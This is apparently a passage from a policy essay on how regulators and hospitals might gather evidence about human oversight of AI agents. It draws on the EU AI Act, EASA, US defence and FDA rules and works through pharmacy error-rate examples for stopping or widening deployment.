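Article 60 of the Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the testing is optional and providers need the participants' consent and a plan approved by the authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, the testing framework became applicable on 2 August 2026. It came into effect well before the duties that providers would be testing against, so they could use the interval to collect field evidence.

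The 2026 amendments added a similar option for products in transport, including aviation. Under *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states may choose whether to set up their own frameworks for such tests. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather reliable data and check whether the AI system meets the legal requirements.

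The requirements include Article 14, so a provider could use such a test to measure how well people oversee the system. The definition does not require this, but the testing plan must describe the population and period the test covers. Those details would let a reader judge expertise and duration, two of the conditions for transferring evidence. Reports of laboratory studies often leave both unclear.

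Once a system is on the market, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems, but the text does not mention interaction with people.

In the pharmacy, a provider who recorded only the agent's proposals could report 95 per cent accuracy every year even if the number of wrong doses on the wards quadrupled. The hospital has a record of what its pharmacists changed. Article 72 allows deployers to supply such data, and a provider who took Article 14 seriously would ask for it. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Adding a line to that template for the share of errors that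 overseers catch would close much of the gap.

### Aviation, defence and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has guidance specifically on human-AI teaming, and describes its approach as human-centred, risk-based and covering a system's whole life. It divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person. Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, includes systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, advanced automation, the person may be in another place, or there may be no person at all. As people check less, more of the safety case has to depend on the machine.

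EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act. According to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace, they cover human factors and ethics as well as assurance of the AI itself, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Including human factors gives applicants a reason to test crews and systems together. But the specifications are still only proposed, and covering human factors is weaker than requiring applicants to measure how often crews catch the system's errors.

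The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing to check that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. It also requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. US law separately defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment suits "typical military users".

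A test under the 2023 directive would use representative people with a working machine, which is more than most laboratory studies offer. However, the directive sets no minimum for the share of the weapon's errors that operators must catch, and it does not require testers to follow the same crews for months. Defence policy may have changed since 2023.

In war, unlike in hospitals, an enemy may look for the conditions in which an agent errs most, which would make an error rate from a test a poor guide. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) describes AI systems as still brittle, because they can fail in surprising ways and an enemy can deceive them. Armed forces also want autonomous machines partly because they can keep working when communications fail, but nobody can check them then. Suppose an agent errs on 5 per cent of missions and people catch 90 per cent of the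 errors when the radio link works, but the link fails on 10 per cent of missions and people then catch none. Uncaught errors would occur on 0.95 per cent of missions (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5), nearly double the 0.5 per cent with a perfect link.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given the clearest support in principle for assessing joint performance. In 2021, it published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices with the Canadian and British regulators, including that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA has also issued guidance recommending studies in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. These studies measure doctors and software together, but they use stored images and usually end before doctors can form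 new habits.

Neither the principles nor the guidance is binding. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, which suggests it had not settled on a method. The request did not require anyone to collect the data.

| Rule or policy | Evidence about the machine | Evidence about people and machine together |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that allows oversight | No measurement required; people must be able to oversee the system |
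| AI Act, Articles 60 and 60a | Optional real-world tests of compliance | Possible within a test, but not required |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance throughout the system's life | Not mentioned, though oversight is among the requirements to monitor |
| EASA proposals | Assurance of the AI | Human factors included; specifications not final |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic testing | Realistic tests involve operators, but with no set level of joint performance |
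| FDA principles and guidance | Performance of the device | Recommended, not binding |

### The case for field evidence before approval

A regulator could refuse to approve an agent until its developer has tested it with the people who will use it, in the place where they work. The best argument for this is that patients and passengers bear the risk, usually without having agreed to it. Many safety cases rely on a person as the safeguard, and patients and passengers can reasonably expect someone to have checked that this safeguard works.

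Fair comparisons are also harder to make after approval, once staff depend on an agent, as METR found with programmers. A developer with paying customers also has less reason to look for problems. Testing before approval need not cause a long delay, since a few weeks of observation in the Thai clinics might have revealed the trouble with rejected photographs and slow uploads.

Delay is still the strongest objection. A trial as long as the Swedish one on breast screening could outlast several versions of the software. If regulators demanded a new trial for every version, hospitals would either use old agents or have none. Without new trials, the evidence would gradually stop applying to the agent in use.

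### The case for limited deployment

The alternative is to approve an agent for a few sites, monitor it closely, and collect the missing evidence there. Some evidence can only come from actual use. The US Air Force had to install its ground-collision avoidance system before it could count the pilots the system saved, and pilots would have died if it had waited for that count.

Waiting can do harm in the pharmacy too. Suppose the hospital supplies 100,000 doses a year, and 1.5 per cent are wrong without the agent. If the team really achieves an error rate of 0.5 per cent, each year of delay means 1,000 avoidable errors. If checking falls to 60 per cent, the team's error rate is 2 per cent, and using the agent everywhere causes 500 additional errors a year. Trying it first on wards that use 20,000 doses would limit the additional errors to about 100 and show which error rate the team achieves.

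This reasoning works where errors are common enough to count and mild enough to correct. It is much weaker for an agent that might bring down an airliner once in a million flights. A limited deployment would almost certainly end without a crash, so it would provide little evidence of safety, and a crash would be a disaster. Most of the evidence for such an agent has to come before deployment, from simulators, silent running and live exercises. The first deployments should then be restricted to conditions where a person can take over or the system can stop safely.

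For many other agents, the two policies are more alike than they seem. A supervised trial before approval and a limited deployment after it could look identical to a nurse. The important difference is that if nobody collects the evidence, the agent stays out of use under the stricter policy but remains in use under the other. A regulator who chooses limited deployment can remove much of this difference by giving the approval an expiry date, so that the developer has to produce the data to keep the approval.

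### When to stop and when to widen

The hospital should set the conditions for stopping or widening the deployment before it begins, because people who have invested in an agent will find reasons to continue. If the limit is 1 per cent, a team exactly at the limit would give about 20 wrong doses in a sample of 2,000.

If the second pharmacist finds 12 or fewer, the hospital has good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, because a team at the limit would do that well only about 4 per cent of the time. The hospital could then add more wards. If she finds 29 or more, the rate is very probably above the limit and the hospital should stop. If she finds 13 to 28, it could keep the deployment at the same size and continue sampling. A team with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would have about a 79 per cent chance of qualifying for expansion on the first sample.

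A cautious hospital might stop at 21, when its best estimate first exceeds the limit, and accept that it will sometimes withdraw an agent that was safe enough. This is reasonable if the pharmacy worked well before the agent arrived, but less so if stopping means returning to a more dangerous way of working. The hospital also has to decide in advance how often to check the results, because if it checks every week and expands the agent's use after the first good result, it will eventually do so by chance.

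An average can hide a decline in performance. If the team lets through wrong doses 0.5 per cent of the time in the first half of the sample and 2 per cent in the second, the total is about 25 wrong doses, which is within the range for continuing even though the team's error rate is now twice its limit. The hospital should therefore judge the latest months separately, and should not expand the deployment until it has lasted long enough for habits to settle.

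Some events should stop the deployment without any calculation. If an uncaught error causes a death, the hospital should stop at least until investigators know how it happened. It should also stop if the sampling lapses or if its pharmacists can no longer cover the work when the agent fails. After a software update, the hospital should return to a smaller deployment unless tests on recorded cases show few new errors.

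Expansion should meet the same conditions as any other transfer of evidence. Good results on general wards support adding another general ward with similar staff and the same version of the agent. Adding the children's ward would require a new claim and a new sample, because the doses, errors and consequences are different there.
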